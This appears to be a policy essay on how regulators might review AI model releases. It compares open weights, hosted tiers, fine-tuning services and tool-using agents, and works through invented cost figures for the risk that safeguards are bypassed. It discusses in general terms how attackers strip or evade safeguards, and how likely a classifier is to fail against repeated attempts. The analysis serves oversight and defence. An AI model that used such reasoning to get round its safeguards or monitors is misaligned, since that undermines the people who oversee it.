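Open weights are the easiest case to decide. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects that downloading a frontier model's weights achieves little without the computers and software to run it well. This limits what ordinary users can do, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Z.ai and the social enterprise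 Concordia AI, points out that a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. It recommends judging open models by the most a well-resourced group could get out of them, and closed models as their providers run them.

A developer can at least delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible, but the delay is useful only if the developer is willing to stop when early tests go badly. Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. The framework presents this as a good example, though Z.ai is not an independent judge of its own release. In September Anthropic, a competitor, argued that the freely downloadable model posed a major risk of cyberattacks.

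Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can unlock only what the service lets them train, and the developer can retest or delete any altered copy. If the developer doesn't retest altered copies, the reviewer should assume that customers will remove the model's refusals, and should test the most capable copy the service would allow.

Each access tier needs its own decision. Approved customers already have the blocked abilities, so the reviewer should test their tier without the safeguards and examine how the developer chooses and supervises those customers. On the public tier, unlocking these abilities requires bypassing the safeguards, which took a few days of expert work for Claude Fable 5. Narayanan and Kapoor note that misuse is easier to recognise from hundreds of requests by one account than from a single request. They also complain that developers publish too little for anyone to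 know how well this monitoring works. Developers can close an account, and Anthropic switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after the June directive, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

The hardest case is an agent with new tools. *AI Safety* (2026) treats a model combined with its software, tools and safeguards as a new system that needs its own assessment. If a customer connects a hosted agent to a company's email and bank account, the developer can see the agent's requests but may not know whether a tool called "submit" saves a draft or sends money. The developer can stop the agent within minutes, but that may be too late because a payment can go through in seconds. A reviewer might reasonably approve tools that only read information and require a new test for any that can send, spend or delete.

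### An invented case

Suppose a hosted model exceeds the danger threshold on a hacking test only when its safeguards are off. After a configuration review, the developer can sell it to the public. After a platform review, for the next year only vetted customers can use it. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

If the public is kept out, users lose benefits worth 300. Letting the public in leads to harm of 20 from minor misuse and a 5 per cent chance that a bypass spreads and causes another 2,000 of damage. Expected harm after the configuration review is 20 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 120. If vetted customers cause no harm, expected harm after the platform review is zero. A reviewer who counted only harm would always prefer the platform review, but when lost benefits are included, the expected loss is 120 after the configuration review and 300 after the platform review.

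| Invented case | Chance of unlocking | Damage added if unlocked | Expected harm if public | Benefits lost if restricted | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, bypass unlikely | 5% | 2,000 | 120 | 300 | Configuration review |
| Hosted, bypass likelier | 20% | 2,000 | 420 | 300 | Platform review |
| Weights published | 95% | 2,000 | 1,920 | 300 | Platform review |
| Weights published, similar open model exists | 95% | 200 | 210 | 300 | Configuration review |

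For the hosted model, which review does better depends on the chance of a bypass. The two do equally well when that chance is (300 − 20) / 2,000, or 14 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell 10 per cent from 20. Even the extensive tests of Fable 5's safeguards gave conflicting impressions of how hard a bypass was to find.

The developer's response speed can matter even more. If the 2,000 of damage would build up steadily over ten weeks and the developer stops it after one, the damage falls to 200. Expected harm is then 60, even with a 20 per cent chance of a bypass. Measuring how quickly the developer responds may therefore be more useful than refining the estimated chance of a bypass.

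For published weights, unlocking is nearly certain, and the result depends on how much damage the release adds, which Narayanan and Kapoor call its marginal risk. The last row assumes that an existing open model would have made nine-tenths of the damage possible. That assumption needs testing. When American and British government testers evaluated the open model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it never reached the most severe outcome on 41 attack-writing tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20, so publishing the weights of one of those models would have added a great deal of potential damage.

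The size of the worst outcome can also outweigh every other factor. If that outcome were a pandemic costing a trillion dollars, the break-even chance of unlocking would fall from 14 per cent to about one in 3,600. No available test of safeguards could show that the chance is that low. Platform review is therefore much easier to justify for biological weapons than for most hacking, even when the model is hosted.

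### Testing the model once and approving a range of configurations

A mixed approach combines the two reviews. The reviewer first tests the model for attainable capability, with its safeguards off and the best tools and training that the relevant attackers could afford. The reviewer then tests the proposed limits in combination and approves a range of configurations. The developer can make any change within that range without asking, but needs another review to go outside it.

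An approval for a hosted model might allow web search, running code, up to $100 of computation per task, and fine-tuning on up to a million tokens if each fine-tuned copy is checked. It might also require the safeguards to stop a stated share of disguised requests, and it might expire after six months. The developer could then reword the hidden instructions without another review, or replace a classifier with one that passed the same test. It would have to go back to the reviewer to raise the computation limit to $1,000 per task.

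The second review can be short, because the first has already measured how the model responds to more computation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly recommends retesting only the affected parts after a material change, such as new tools or a different form of release. If a full review costs $500,000 and a short one $50,000, and four of a year's 40 changes go outside the limits, the mixed approach costs $700,000, compared with $20 million for repeating the full review after every change.

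Configuration review is of little use for open weights, because the developer can't hold users to any limits. The approved range has to include everything the relevant attackers could do, so the review becomes an ordinary platform review. A configuration review is still useful to a company that builds a product on those weights. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* argues for holding both model makers and the companies that build on their models responsible, and warns that rules aimed only at the latter can make products less safe.

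### Who pays and who gets access

The developer is the obvious party to pay for the first review, because it profits from the model and its choices determine what needs testing. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the social costs of misuse for the same reason. But they point out that a developer has little reason to look hard for dangerous uses it can't prevent, since it would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model with those uses. Letting a company choose and pay its own tester could create the same problem. The problem would be smaller if the developer paid a fee to a public body, which then appointed the tester.

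Fees would be harder on developers that give their models away. Amodei's exemption for less capable models would protect most small companies and universities. Someone who modifies a model could pay only for testing the change, though even that might be too much for a volunteer.

Delay is another drawback. The presidential adviser David Sacks dismissed an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences). He predicted long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, according to Fortune (2026). The mixed approach would shorten the queues for updates but not for the first review. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and believes that China might cooperate on biological weapons risks. If China did not take part, a platform review in the United States would delay American models, while comparable Chinese ones would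 still become available a few months later.

Outsiders need more access for a platform review than for a configuration review. They can test a public product through an ordinary account, but testing its attainable capability requires a version without safeguards. Fully auditing an open model requires its weights and internal activity. Outsiders can get all of this access once an open model is released, but by then it is too late to withdraw the model. For a closed model, they depend on the developer, which may refuse, as Anthropic did when AISI wanted to test the 5.1 models before release. A reviewer without enough access should report a lower bound on what the model can do, and approve the release only if the configuration would still be acceptable with a much more capable model.

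Developers themselves have done few such tests of open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. Requiring platform review would therefore make most developers do work they have not previously reported.

### Abilities that nobody has seen

No reviewer can list every ability a model might turn out to have. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that no benchmark can guarantee how a model will behave after release while nobody understands the mechanisms behind its behaviour.

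This is a serious problem for platform review, which is meant to cover everything a product could do but in practice covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. Reviewers can narrow this gap, though not close it, by testing general skills that many attacks need, such as long-term planning and finding errors in code. Narayanan and Kapoor would use such tests mainly to warn defenders early enough to prepare, which is a more realistic aim than certifying a model as safe.

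A configuration can sometimes protect against abilities that reviewers haven't listed. The hot-dog app's users can't exploit an unknown ability, because the app gives only two answers. This protection weakens as the product becomes more useful. An assistant that can write any text, run code and use the internet lets users access almost every unknown ability, so a configuration review has to rely on the same incomplete list of abilities.

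### Where the comparison with hardware breaks down

Export control and defence procurement offer useful ways to think about locked functions, but they deal with objects that somebody has to make and move, such as routers. Someone who obtains a model's weights can make a thousand identical copies at almost no cost. Export officials can tolerate a few illegal sales because each adds a limited number of machines, but a single leak of weights can defeat the control completely.

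Governments have met this problem before with encryption software. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and government decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions. The weights of a frontier model are also a file, though one far too large to print.

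Part of the comparison still holds because running the file takes computers. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium, while Amodei wants to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models and limit how many copies an attacker runs. It does much less to stop someone who needs one copy for a few hours, especially now that researchers can compress some capable models to run on a single graphics card.

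The locks also differ in strength. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to guess, whereas an AI classifier will sometimes be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, distinguishes controls in the training data, in the weights and in the surrounding system. It finds that each has its own weaknesses and recommends combining the three.

Suppose a classifier stops 99 per cent of disguised requests and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, though the attacker may open another account. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and can reuse a disguise that works. A reviewer therefore can't describe the lock's strength with a single percentage,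 and the approval also has to state how many attempts the developer allows, how quickly it notices them, and how easily a banned user can return.
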